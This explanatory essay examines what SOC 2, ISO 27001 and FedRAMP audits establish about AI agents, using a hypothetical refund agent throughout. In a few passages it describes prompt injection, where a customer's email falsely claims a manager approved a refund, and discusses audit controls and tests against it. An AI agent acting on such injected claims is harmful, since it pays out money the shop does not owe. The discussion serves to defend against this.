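# What Security Certifications Say About the Safety of AI Agents

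## What are SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, and why are sellers of AI agents asked for them?

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP are schemes under which an outside examiner checks how a company protects its customers' information. Businesses and government agencies rely on the results when choosing software suppliers. The schemes developed before today's AI agents, around outsourcing and cloud computing, in which a supplier's machines hold the programs and data and customers reach them over the internet. Buyers now ask sellers of AI agents for them too, often before looking at how the agent behaves.

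An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or code, with limited human direction. A program that drafts replies for a clerk to check and send is hardly an agent, but it becomes one if the model can send the replies and credit customers' cards itself. Agent safety means that the agent avoids harmful actions in use, including when someone attacks it, when it makes a mistake, or when the model pursues something its users did not ask for. This overlaps with data security. An agent that mails one customer's order history to another has failed at both, but an agent can also do harm without leaking data.

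In auditing, a control is a rule, procedure or technical measure that an organisation uses to limit a risk, such as requiring a manager's approval before a new employee can open the customer database. Assurance is an independent party's conclusion, based on evidence, that a claim meets stated criteria. It therefore applies to a specific claim, not to a company in general. Scope is the set of systems, services, locations and dates that the audit covers. The audit gives no assurance about anything outside its scope.

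### How the three differ

In everyday business speech all three go by the name of "certification", which hides real differences.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller gets | An attestation report: an accountant's opinion on the company's own claim about its controls | A certificate that the company's system for managing information security meets the standard | The status "FedRAMP Certified", which supports each agency's decision whether to authorize the service |
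| Who sets the criteria | AICPA, the American accountants' professional body | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | FedRAMP, a US government programme |
| Who audits | An accounting firm | A certification body | Usually an independent assessor, with FedRAMP as final assessor |
| Who pays the auditor | The seller | The seller | The seller |
| Who reads the result | Customers and other specified parties | Customers, partners, often the public | Federal agencies |

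SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. In a SOC 2 audit, the auditor judges a company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management decides which services and categories the audit will cover, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), written when the scheme was new. Management also chooses between a Type 1 report, on whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report, which also covers whether they worked over a period. Accountants dislike the phrase "SOC 2 certified" because the result is an opinion, not a pass mark. The Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains why the report is not a certification, and the same journal's *Promises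 of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance" either. The full report goes only to readers who know enough about the system to understand it, but a company can commission a shorter public version, SOC 3, to post on its website.

ISO 27001 sets requirements for the management system an organisation uses to govern information security, meaning its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. ISO writes the standard, and other organisations certify companies against it. Buyers can check whether a certifier is accredited, which means a recognised body has confirmed that it is competent and impartial. ISO (2022) describes the certificate as one way to show customers that a company is "committed and able to manage information securely and safely". Companies may also follow the standard without seeking a certificate.

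FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, covers cloud services for the US government. An authorization is a government decision to accept the risk of using a service, and each agency makes that decision for itself. FedRAMP's role is to ensure that the agency has reliable evidence for the decision. Until June 2026, FedRAMP's own approval was also called "authorization"; new rules renamed it "certification" to distinguish it from the agency's decision, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The same rules renamed the security levels Low, Moderate and High as Classes B, C and D and added an entry-level Class A below them. Under the definitions that FedRAMP (2026) published with the rules, a "FedRAMP Certified" service still meets the legal requirement to be "FedRAMP authorized", so both terms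 are still in use. AI companies' own pages mostly use the older terms.

The seller pays in every case, and the bill can be large. Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, found that large American companies in the S&P 500 index with SOC audits paid their auditors about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees than otherwise similar companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, paid $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018. These figures are for very large firms, and a start-up with one product pays far less. The $900,000 estimate also combines SOC 2 with SOC 1, a sister report on controls that affect customers' financial statements.

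### How the request became routine

The habit began with outsourcing. A company that hands its payroll or its patient records to another firm stays answerable for them, yet it can no longer walk down the corridor and see who has the keys. Before 2011 it could read the supplier's own description of its security, but suppliers followed no common criteria in writing such descriptions, and there was no recognised form of independent report on anything beyond financial reporting. What did exist was SAS 70, an auditing standard for controls that bear on a customer's financial statements. Suppliers stretched it. Schoenfeld recounts that companies advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified" to suggest that somebody had checked their customer-facing systems in general, a use the standard was never meant for. The AICPA introduced the SOC reports in 2011 partly to end that confusion. (ISO 27001 was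 already available by then; it grew out of a British standard of 1999 and took its present name in 2005.)

Schoenfeld gives the example of Capital One, a bank that keeps checking-account balances on the computers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The bank and its auditor need to know that Amazon's controls over that data work. Amazon cannot let every customer send in its own inspectors without constant disruption, so it hires the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its systems and shares the report with its corporate customers. Amazon listed 92 controls as in scope for one such audit. Sharing one audit saves everybody effort because customers of a data centre mostly want to know the same things about it.

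No general law requires an American company to have a SOC audit, so the pressure comes from customers. A supplier without an audit may lose the contract, as Schoenfeld points out, and some customers cannot get a clean opinion on their own accounts unless the supplier has had one. AICPA's *Auditing fraud risk during a pandemic* cites a 2020 survey of accounting firms in which the number of SOC 2 engagements had risen by almost 50% from the previous two years. AICPA's *SOC Survey Results* (2023), based on more than 400 firms, links growth of that size to rising awareness of IT security at third parties. In 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* described the market as one that "continues to expand".

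The best recent figure on what buyers require comes from an August 2025 survey by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity staff. It covered 1,062 people with security duties at organisations that bought IT or security services from outside. In ISC2's *The State of Supply Chain Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), 77% said they required suppliers to comply with standards such as ISO 27001, SOC 2 or those of NIST, the US government's standards institute. This was the most common requirement, followed by security audits, attestations or assessments at 71%. Only 5% said their organisations required no controls. The share requiring compliance with standards was 84% in financial services and 87% among military organisations and their contractors. The survey does not separate SOC 2 from the other standards, and it covers IT suppliers of every kind, so it does not show how often buyers of AI agents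 in particular ask for SOC 2. Asked about the biggest challenge in securing their supply chains, some respondents named having to take vendors at their word, in phrases like "trust but can't verify".

AI products entered this system as one more kind of cloud service. A purchasing department that already has a form for software suppliers sends it to AI suppliers too. The federal government hurried this along in its own market. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the agency that houses FedRAMP, announced a "major initiative" to prioritize services that offer federal workers conversational AI for routine use (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP as a whole was also speeding up. By mid-2024 it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years (FedRAMP, 2025). In November 2026 its public list, the FedRAMP Marketplace, listed 557 services, and the additions of the preceding 30 days included the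 AI search company Perplexity and the AI coding tools Cursor and Replit.

A cloud provider can also now use a SOC 2 Type II assessment from the past 12 months towards FedRAMP's entry-level Class A, according to the audit firm Schellman, although it must still apply to FedRAMP and meet some further rules. A start-up that buys a SOC 2 report to satisfy its first corporate customer has therefore already done some of the work needed to sell to the government.

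### What the leading AI companies hold

OpenAI has documents from all three schemes. Its *Trust Portal* has a SOC 2 Type 2 report for customers, which runs from July 2025 to June 2026. The report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes what it should, completely and accurately. OpenAI also has an ISO 27001 certificate, and its *Security & privacy* page lists ISO 42001, a newer standard for the management of AI. In April 2026 the company announced a FedRAMP Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API, which other firms use to build products on its models (OpenAI, 2026). Agencies still had to make their own authorization decisions before using either.

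Some of these audits already cover agents. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated July 28, lists the coding assistant Codex as in scope for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. Presence, a platform on which businesses run voice and chat agents for customers and staff, is in scope for two of the three. OpenAI counts a product as in scope "when it is covered by the controls assessed under that framework", so the status describes the controls around Codex or Presence and doesn't establish how either product behaves.

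Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for its commercial products. Claude for Government has FedRAMP High status, as does Claude when an agency uses it through the government versions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, but Claude Enterprise, the ordinary corporate product, does not. Since July 2026, government customers have been able to try two agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, inside a FedRAMP High environment, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026).

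Anthropic answers the question of whether the models themselves have FedRAMP authorization by saying that "AI models are software components, not cloud services". Authorization applies to the hosted service in which the model runs. The same model can therefore run both inside and outside a FedRAMP High service, and its answers need not differ.

### The refund agent

Suppose a small company sells online shops an agent that handles customer-service email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order in the shop's records and, if a refund seems due, issues one of up to 100 dollars without human approval. The company pays another firm for access to the model that makes these decisions, and has built the instructions, the connections to the order system and the refund tool around it. A shop considering the agent asks for a SOC 2 report. The company sends a clean Type 2 report, which means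 that an accountant found, without reservations, that the company described its system fairly and that its controls were well designed and worked throughout the period the report covers.

The shop's owner wants to be sure that a programmer who left the company in March can no longer open the shop's customer records. The owner also wants to be sure that no single refund can exceed $100, whatever the model outputs. That depends on whether the limit is in the refund tool's code or only in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow. Even with a firm limit, the owner needs the agent to pay only people who are owed money, since a thousand mistaken refunds of $100 would total $100,000. A customer could also commit fraud through prompt injection, which is planting text in what a model reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, the customer could send an email telling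 the model that a manager has already approved the refund. Finally, the seller doesn't control the model itself, and the model's supplier may replace it with a newer version after the audit period has ended.

An examiner would need different evidence for each of these claims: a list of user accounts for the one about the departed programmer, the code for the one about the cap, and a large batch of test emails for the one about fraud. The accountant who signed the report gathered only some kinds of evidence, under criteria that the AICPA wrote and within a scope that the company chose, so the report may support only some of the claims about this agent.

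## What does a SOC 2 auditor test?

A SOC 2 auditor tests a company's controls against the promises the company has made to its customers. The company's management describes the system, chooses which categories the audit will cover and lists the controls. The auditor then gathers evidence on whether those controls suit their purpose and, in a Type 2 examination, whether staff carried them out.

A Type 2 report consists of a description of the system, a written assertion by management, and the auditor's report, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco and Best's written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans. The auditor's report contains the opinion, the tests and their results. Distribution of Type 2 reports is restricted, but a few are online. One of them, ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024),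 covers software that corporate legal departments use to manage contracts. The software includes Leah, an AI contract analyst that reads contracts and fills in key dates and obligations.

### What the company prepares

Management's description explains what the service does, which machines and software it runs on, who operates it, what data it handles and what its boundaries are. The AICPA has nine criteria for this description. The accounting firm Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) explains that the 2018 version added two of them, which require the company to disclose system incidents and its principal commitments to customers. ContractPod Technologies listed commitments on role-based access and encryption, and reported no significant incidents since its last review.

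Many of the criteria in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to customers, usually made in contracts, service agreements or public statements, and the way the system must work to keep them. Two companies can therefore meet the same criterion after promising quite different things.

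Management also signs an assertion. The president and chief technology officer of ContractPod Technologies confirmed "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that the description was accurate, that the controls were suitably designed and that they had operated effectively all year. The auditor's opinion addresses the same three points.

SOC 2 audits can cover different categories, though security is compulsory in practice. The AICPA allows an auditor to report on any category by itself, but the criteria for every category include a shared set, the common criteria, which makes up the entire security category. The other categories are optional and add their own criteria: three for availability, two for confidentiality, five for processing integrity and a longer list for privacy.

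The criteria set aims, and the company decides how to meet them. Under criterion CC6.3, for example, a company should grant and remove access according to people's roles, with attention to least privilege (nobody has more access than the job needs) and segregation of duties (nobody can complete a risky transaction alone). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and its *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers the security of the platform on which it runs those tests. METR listed four controls for CC6.3: a written access policy, access based on job role, a checklist for departing staff, and a quarterly review of everyone's access.

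The AICPA also lists points of focus under each criterion, which are examples of what a good control might cover. They are not binding, so a company may adapt them or use others, and the auditor need not assess whether it has addressed each one. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). The examples still have some influence, since EY warned in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) that companies might have to change their controls and disclosures. The 2022 version is still in force, and QuesTek (2026), a materials-design company, used it for the year to February 2026. The compliance-software company Secureframe says the AICPA's proposed replacement would apply only to engagements beginning on or after December 31, 2027.

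### The nine groups of common criteria

The 33 common criteria fall into nine groups, CC1 to CC9. The 17 in CC1 to CC5 are principles of internal control from COSO, an American committee whose framework companies also use for financial reporting. These principles could apply to businesses outside the software industry too. The other 16, in CC6 to CC9, deal more directly with computer systems. The table's examples for CC1 to CC6 are controls that METR listed, and those for CC7 to CC9 come from ContractPod Technologies.

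| Group | Subject | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment: integrity, oversight by the board, competent staff | Background checks on new employees |
| CC2 | Communication and information | A support system through which users can report failures |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | A yearly risk assessment that considers fraud |
| CC4 | Monitoring of the controls themselves | A yearly self-assessment of whether controls work |
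| CC5 | Control activities: choosing controls and putting them into policies | A yearly review of security policies |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | A quarterly review of who has access |
| CC7 | System operations: spotting and handling security problems | A response team that investigates incidents |
| CC8 | Change management | Management approval before a change goes live |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation: business disruption and suppliers | A yearly assessment of the risks from suppliers |

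One control can apply to several criteria. METR's yearly risk assessment appears under four, so the length of a control list is a poor measure of how much a company does.

### How the auditor tests the controls

METR's report is a Type 1, so it covers only the design of the controls on a single date, August 1, 2025. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively, but did not test whether they did. The report therefore shows that METR had a sound plan to review access every quarter, but not whether it carried out the reviews.

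Type 2 examinations cover periods of different lengths. ContractPod Technologies had twelve months examined, while *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from the travel company ATPI, covers three, from December 2024 to February 2025. The recent periods in Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* on Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, are five months long and overlap by a month, which leaves no gap between reports. A three-month period would give the auditor only one quarterly access review to examine.

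Auditors have four basic methods. ContractPod Technologies' auditor used three of them to test an anonymous hotline for reporting unethical behaviour. The auditor asked a senior security engineer about the hotline (inquiry), watched an employee call the number (observation), and read the employee handbook and the hotline number (inspection). The fourth method is reperformance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently. To reperform an access review, for instance, the auditor would compare the list of active accounts with the list of current staff, without relying on the company's own comparison.

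Inquiry is the weakest of these methods by itself, because the auditor is taking the company's word. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed or overly automated report may rely on it too heavily. A buyer can check for this in the auditor's report, which describes the test for each control.

When a control operates many times a year, the auditor checks a sample of cases. ContractPod Technologies' auditor inspected background checks for "a sample of new hires" and tickets for "a sample of system changes", but those entries don't give the sample sizes. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies to ask about sampling before they hire an auditor, and a customer reading the report could ask too.

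If a control did not work as the company stated, the auditor records an exception. Most entries in the ContractPod Technologies report read "No exceptions noted". In a few, the auditor recorded that the control had no occasion to operate. For example, the company requires staff to acknowledge changes to the employee handbook, but the handbook did not change that year, so the auditor had no acknowledgements to inspect. Counting exceptions does not distinguish these controls from the ones that passed.

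An exception doesn't automatically rule out a clean opinion. The auditor judges whether "in all material respects" the controls gave reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the company met its commitments. One late account removal may not matter if another control would have caught it. For a more serious problem, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which approves everything except a stated matter, or an adverse one. An auditor who could not obtain enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, and the AICPA publishes a model for that case, *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*. A report can therefore open with a clean opinion and still list several exceptions in the tables at the back. In the ContractPod Technologies report, those tables run to more than a hundred pages for security alone.

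### Suppliers and customers outside the tests

Most software companies rely on suppliers. In SOC 2 terms, a supplier is a "subservice organization" if the company needs the supplier's controls to keep its own commitments. The company's management chooses whether the audit covers those controls. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests them too, and the supplier's managers sign their own assertion. Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test them, and the company lists the types of control it assumes the supplier has.

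Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* calls the carve-out "by far the more common approach", because the company can finish its audit without the supplier's cooperation. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* says the carve-out may be appropriate when the supplier has its own SOC report or will not commit to taking part. Schellman notes that the company must disclose the supplier's services under either method. A customer who cares about a carved-out supplier's controls has to get and read that supplier's own report.

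AI products raise the question of whether the model provider is a subservice organization. ContractPod Technologies named only Microsoft's cloud, Azure, as one, and listed the controls it expected Azure to have, including guarded data centres and encrypted backups. Its software inventory includes OpenAI and Anthropic as providers of "Large Language Model Services", but the company did not list the controls it expected of them. The auditor inspected the company's reviews of a sample of its suppliers under CC9, but a customer cannot tell whether that sample included the model providers.

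With a carve-out, the company selling the refund agent could improve on this by naming its model provider and stating its assumptions, for instance that the provider keeps the shop's emails confidential and gives notice before it replaces a model. The auditor would still not test either assumption, but the shop's owner would know what to look for in the provider's own report. That report may not cover some of it, such as notice of a new model.

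A company may design its service to rely on controls that customers run themselves, and the auditor's opinion then holds only if they run them. METR listed no such controls. ContractPod Technologies listed nine, including that customers should supervise their own staff's use of the service and tell the company at once about compromised accounts. The seller of the refund agent might expect each shop to close the accounts of its former employees and read a weekly list of refunds. If a shop owner files the report without reading that page, nobody runs the controls that the auditor's opinion depends on.

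### The refund agent's access, alerts and changes

Suppose the seller of the refund agent has had a twelve-month Type 2 examination, and the auditor sampled, say, 25 items for each control that operates repeatedly. A sample of that size can miss rare lapses.

CC6 covers access. Within it, CC6.2 requires the seller to remove credentials when a user's access is no longer authorized, as when the programmer left in March. The seller's control might require a manager to approve each grant of access and the operations team to close a leaver's accounts within three days, the limit METR sets itself. The auditor asks for the ticket system's record of every access change in the year, and uses the personnel department's list of leavers to check that the tickets are complete. If there are 180 changes, the auditor might pick 25 and compare each ticket with the manager's approval and the date the account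 actually opened or closed. If all 25 agree, the owner has good reason to think that the seller handled access properly throughout the year, and can be fairly confident that it closed the programmer's accounts on time, even if that ticket was not among the 25.

The agent has credentials too. The AICPA's points of focus apply CC6.1 to software as well as people, and CC6.3 covers access to "functions" along with data. The seller could therefore list a control that lets the agent read only one shop's orders and call only a refund tool whose code rejects anything over $100. Sampling 25 refunds would add little, because the code treats every request alike until somebody changes it. The auditor could instead read the code and request a $101 refund in a test copy of the system. If the tool refuses, and the change records show that nobody altered the limit during the year, the owner has good evidence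 that the cap was in force throughout. If the limit is only a sentence in the model's instructions, an inspection can confirm that the sentence was there but not that the model followed it.

Under the monitoring criteria in CC7, a company should watch for anomalies that point to "malicious acts, natural disasters, and errors" (CC7.2) and evaluate what it finds (CC7.3). A plausible control is an automatic alert whenever a shop's daily refunds reach twice their usual number, with a rule that an engineer investigates within one working day and writes down the conclusion. The auditor inspects the alert's settings, obtains a list of all the alerts in the period and selects 25. Each selected alert should have a ticket with a time, a name, a finding and, where something was wrong, a record of what the company did about it.

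A pass establishes that the alert existed and that engineers dealt with the alerts they received. It provides little information about refunds that set off no alert. If a shop normally makes 40 refunds a day and the agent starts paying five more that customers aren't owed, the total stays far below the threshold while the shop loses up to $500 a day. The auditor's sample can't include those refunds because the auditor drew it from a list of alerts. The opinion does cover the alert's design, so a good auditor should ask whether the threshold is low enough to meet the seller's commitments. If the seller has promised only to protect customer data, the auditor has much less reason to object to an alert that misses mistaken refunds.

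The single criterion in CC8 requires the company to authorize, test and approve changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures", among other steps. The 2022 points of focus add that nobody should approve or test their own work, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. The seller's control might require a ticket, a test result and a second person's approval before any change reaches customers. The auditor obtains the full list of releases from the version-control system, where programmers store successive versions of the code, and picks 25 out of perhaps 400. For each of the 25, the auditor checks that, before the release, somebody ran the tests and somebody other than the programmer approved the change.

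If all 25 pass, the owner knows that programmers were not adding untested code to the product, but doesn't know how good the tests were. A test that confirms the refund screen still loads would satisfy this control just as well as a test with 500 fraudulent emails, unless the seller has written the more demanding test into the control.

The list of releases also has to include changes that affect the agent's behaviour. An edit to the model's instructions can alter the agent more than a month of programming, but it will be on the list only if the seller keeps the instructions under version control and treats an edit as a release. If the model provider updates its model without the seller doing anything, there may be no ticket. ContractPod Technologies had fifteen controls under CC8, none of which mentions an AI model, and the auditor noted no exceptions. Three of the tests used samples of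 change tickets, and most of the others relied on policies, settings or lists of users.

### Could the audit cover whether refunds are correct?

A SOC 2 audit could cover an agent's mistakes through the processing integrity category. The AICPA defines this category as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized", and adds that it addresses whether systems achieve their purpose. Criterion PI1.3 covers the processing itself, and PI1.4 covers the output, which the company must deliver accurately and "in accordance with specifications". A mistaken refund clearly falls within this wording.

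The auditor's tests depend on what the seller has specified. If the seller's contract promises that the agent will refund only orders that qualify under the shop's return policy, the seller needs controls that give reasonable assurance of this. Each working day, an employee might check 40 of the previous day's refunds against the orders and the policy, correct any errors, and switch off automatic refunds if more than one of the 40 was wrong. The auditor could pick 25 of the year's roughly 250 working days, inspect the records, and repeat some of the checks to see whether the employee judged the refunds correctly.

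This is the closest an ordinary SOC 2 examination comes to testing what the agent does. If the auditor finds no exceptions, the owner learns that someone competent was checking refunds all year and acting on the results. The employee's records would also contain an error rate, but the auditor doesn't have to include it in the opinion, which is about the controls.

If the contract promises only that the agent will answer customers' emails within five minutes, an auditor examining processing integrity would want evidence about speed, and the seller could pass even if the agent refunds the wrong people. The security category might also cover such errors, since its definition mentions "incorrect processing" and "misuse of software", but there too the auditor works from the seller's commitments and its list of controls.

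Sellers can also leave the category out, and several prominent ones do. OpenAI's current SOC 2 report omits it, and Salesforce's Agentforce reports cover only security, availability and confidentiality. ContractPod Technologies chose the same three, and it makes customers responsible for reviewing the data going into and coming out of the system "for completeness and accuracy". A lawyer can do that before relying on Leah's summary of a contract, but a shop whose agent pays refunds without approval can do it only after the money has gone.

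## What do ISO 27001 and FedRAMP assessors test?

An ISO 27001 auditor tests whether a company has a working process for finding and handling its own security risks. A FedRAMP assessor tests whether a cloud service meets requirements set by the US government. Either assessment can cover some of an AI agent's behaviour. Whether an ISO 27001 audit does so depends largely on the company, while a FedRAMP assessment does so if a general security requirement happens to apply to an agent.

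### Risks and controls in ISO 27001

To get a certificate, a company must meet all the management system requirements in Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 27001. Annex A lists 93 reference controls, and a company may leave out any that it can show it doesn't need.

The company assesses its risks before it chooses controls. Under clause 6.1.2, it decides how to score risks and how much risk it will accept. It then looks for risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in scope, names an owner for each one, and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The company can use any scoring method, as long as repeated assessments produce "consistent, valid and comparable results".

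Clause 6.1.3 covers what the company does about each risk. The company can reduce the risk with controls, stop the activity that causes it, share it with another party, such as an insurer, or accept it. It writes these decisions into a risk treatment plan, and the owner of each risk has to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The company also compares its controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed any it needs. It then draws up a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and the reasons for them, records whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any of Annex A's 93 controls.

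In the 2022 edition of ISO 27001, Annex A has 37 organisational controls (numbered A.5), 8 about people (A.6), 14 physical ones (A.7) and 34 technological ones (A.8). A firm whose staff all work from home might exclude A.7.1, on secure perimeters around premises, and a firm that writes all its own code might exclude A.8.30, on outsourced development. The 2013 edition had 114 controls in 14 groups. Certificates to it stopped being valid at the end of October 2025, but many web pages still use its numbering, under which the control on technical vulnerabilities is A.12.6.1 instead of A.8.8.

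### Prompt injection as a risk the company may list

The seller of the refund agent could add prompt injection to its risk assessment, and the standard would let it either accept the risk or act on it, depending on the attack its team pictures. Suppose the team scores likelihood and damage from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and acts on any risk that scores above 10. If it pictures one customer who talks the agent into one undeserved refund, it might give likelihood a 4 and damage a 1. The score is 4, so the seller accepts the risk and does nothing. If the team pictures a group of fraudsters who share a working email and collect 200 refunds in a weekend, the loss is $20,000. It might then give likelihood a 3 and damage a 4, for a score of 12, and the seller has to act.

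A seller that wants to defend its agent against prompt injection can build on several Annex A controls. It could send the agent several hundred fraudulent emails before each release under A.8.29, which covers security testing during development, and watch for clusters of similar refund requests under A.8.16, which covers monitoring. It could also require new tests whenever the model provider replaces the model under A.5.22, which covers changes in suppliers' services. The seller may add its own controls too, such as holding any refund based on a manager's approval that isn't in the shop's records. Once these controls are in the Statement of Applicability, the auditor can ask for evidence that they operate, so an ordinary ISO 27001 audit can provide some outside scrutiny of the seller's defences.

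The standard does not require the seller to do this, because no clause or control mentions prompt injection or AI models. An auditor who knows the field could still object that a risk assessment for an agent that reads strangers' email is not "valid" unless it covers prompt injection. The objection is strong if an injected email could make the agent reveal customers' records, which is plainly a risk to confidentiality. It is weaker for mistaken refunds, because the shop may lose money even though its information stays secret, accurate and available. Even if the auditor's objection succeeds, the seller can add the risk, give it a low score and accept it. ISO 42001, the newer standard for managing AI, addresses such risks more directly.

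### The ISO 27001 audit cycle

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard that certification bodies follow, divides the certification audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the management system works in practice by interviewing staff, watching them work and inspecting a sample of records. To check control A.5.18, on access rights, the auditor might compare the date in March when the programmer left the refund agent's seller with the date the seller closed the programmer's account.

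If the company fails to meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. The company must correct a major nonconformity, such as having done no risk assessment, before it can get the certificate. For a minor one, such as a single late access review, the certifier can accept a plan to correct it.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier conducts a surveillance audit at least once in each of the first two years and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits cover only the company's internal audits, management's reviews, earlier nonconformities, significant changes and a selection of other matters. The length of an audit depends mainly on how many people work within the scope. This suits an office better than an AI product, because a dozen people can run an agent that handles a million emails a year, and their audit will still be short.

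An ISO 27001 certificate shows the buyer less of this work than a SOC 2 report would. It identifies only the company, the scope and the version of the Statement of Applicability. A shop owner who wants to know about prompt injection has to ask the seller for the Statement. Because the Statement lists controls, not risks, the owner probably also has to ask for the relevant part of the risk assessment.

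### FedRAMP's control baselines

FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, starts from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and is named after the catalogue's fifth revision. No service needs every control. A baseline is the set of controls that applies at a given impact level. The level depends on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause: limited for Low, serious for Moderate, and severe or catastrophic for High.

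The baselines FedRAMP published in 2023 had 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, according to *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate. FedRAMP has since revised them and attached them to Classes B, C and D. Agencies still set an impact level for their own systems, and the separate class names are meant to distinguish FedRAMP's decision from theirs.

Under the current certification rules, which FedRAMP (2026) published in June, least privilege (AC-06) and formal control of configuration changes (CM-03) are compulsory in Classes C and D but not in Class B. If the refund agent's seller sought Class B status, it would have to enforce access rules but would not have to limit the agent's account to the access its tasks require.

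Class C also includes SI-10, on validating input. Programmers usually meet it by checking the length and format of user input and blocking text that a database could run as a command. Prompt injection is a similar problem, since the model treats a customer's words as instructions. But an email that refers to a manager's approval can have a normal length and format, and an honest customer might send one just like it. An assessor could reasonably ask the seller how it applies SI-10 to the agent. The seller could give a weak answer and still point to properly validated web forms.

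### Penetration tests and the independent assessor

In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system with the owner's permission. All three baselines include the control that requires this test, CA-08, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lists it among the controls that an assessor must examine every year, even in Class B. Classes C and D also require independent testers and red team exercises. According to Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, companies used to treat the test as a yearly formality, but it is now one required technique within a continuous duty to look for vulnerabilities.

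In SP 800-53, a "red team" simulates an adversary's attempts to compromise an organisation's systems, whereas AI companies use the phrase for attempts to make a model misbehave. The organisation defines the exercises. The seller of the refund agent could have its red team send the agent fraudulent emails, but it would also satisfy the control if the team only tried to steal an administrator's password and never tested the model.

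The provider hires an independent assessor recognised by FedRAMP to examine the service. Under FedRAMP's guidance, assessors check whether the provider did what it documented (verification) and whether that produces the intended result (validation). They should inspect the live service, since documentation "cannot prove that a measure exists or works". They can review a complete set of automated results where one is available, and use samples where a full review would add little. They also interview engineers about how the service can fail, then test the explanations.

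Validation is the part of FedRAMP most likely to test how an agent behaves. If the seller has documented a filter meant to stop fraudulent emails, the assessor should find out whether it stops them, and a screenshot of the filter's settings isn't enough. But the assessor works from the measures the seller documented and the rules that apply to the seller. If the seller has no such filter, the assessor has nothing to validate, unless they treat the gap as a failure under a broader control.

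For Classes B to D, the assessment must be no more than three months old when the provider applies, or up to nine months old if the assessor reviews what has changed. The provider must also have checked its own package of evidence within the seven days before applying. Further assessments follow every year. FedRAMP can assess a service itself, but only if it has expressly prioritised that service, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) calls this "extremely rare".

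Class A requires much less. A provider submits its SOC 2 Type II report and adds only evidence on some further rules and seven security indicators. It can choose to have an assessor check the package before it applies. FedRAMP asks for a proper explanation of each item and warns providers that writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful".

### The agency's decision and continuous monitoring

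Each agency decides for itself whether to accept the risk of using a FedRAMP-authorized product. FedRAMP changed its vocabulary in 2026 partly because many people had taken an authorization for a "blanket risk acceptance" across the whole government, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*. A 2022 law directs agencies to lean towards accepting products FedRAMP has already approved, but they can still demand more security, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

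The agency's decision is the natural point to ask about an agent's behaviour, because only the agency knows what work the agent will do. One agency may want an assistant to summarise public documents, and another may want an agent to approve benefit payments. Both can start from the same FedRAMP package, but the second would have good reason to ask for tests that the package doesn't contain. The pressure to reuse approvals discourages such requests, though agencies can still make them.

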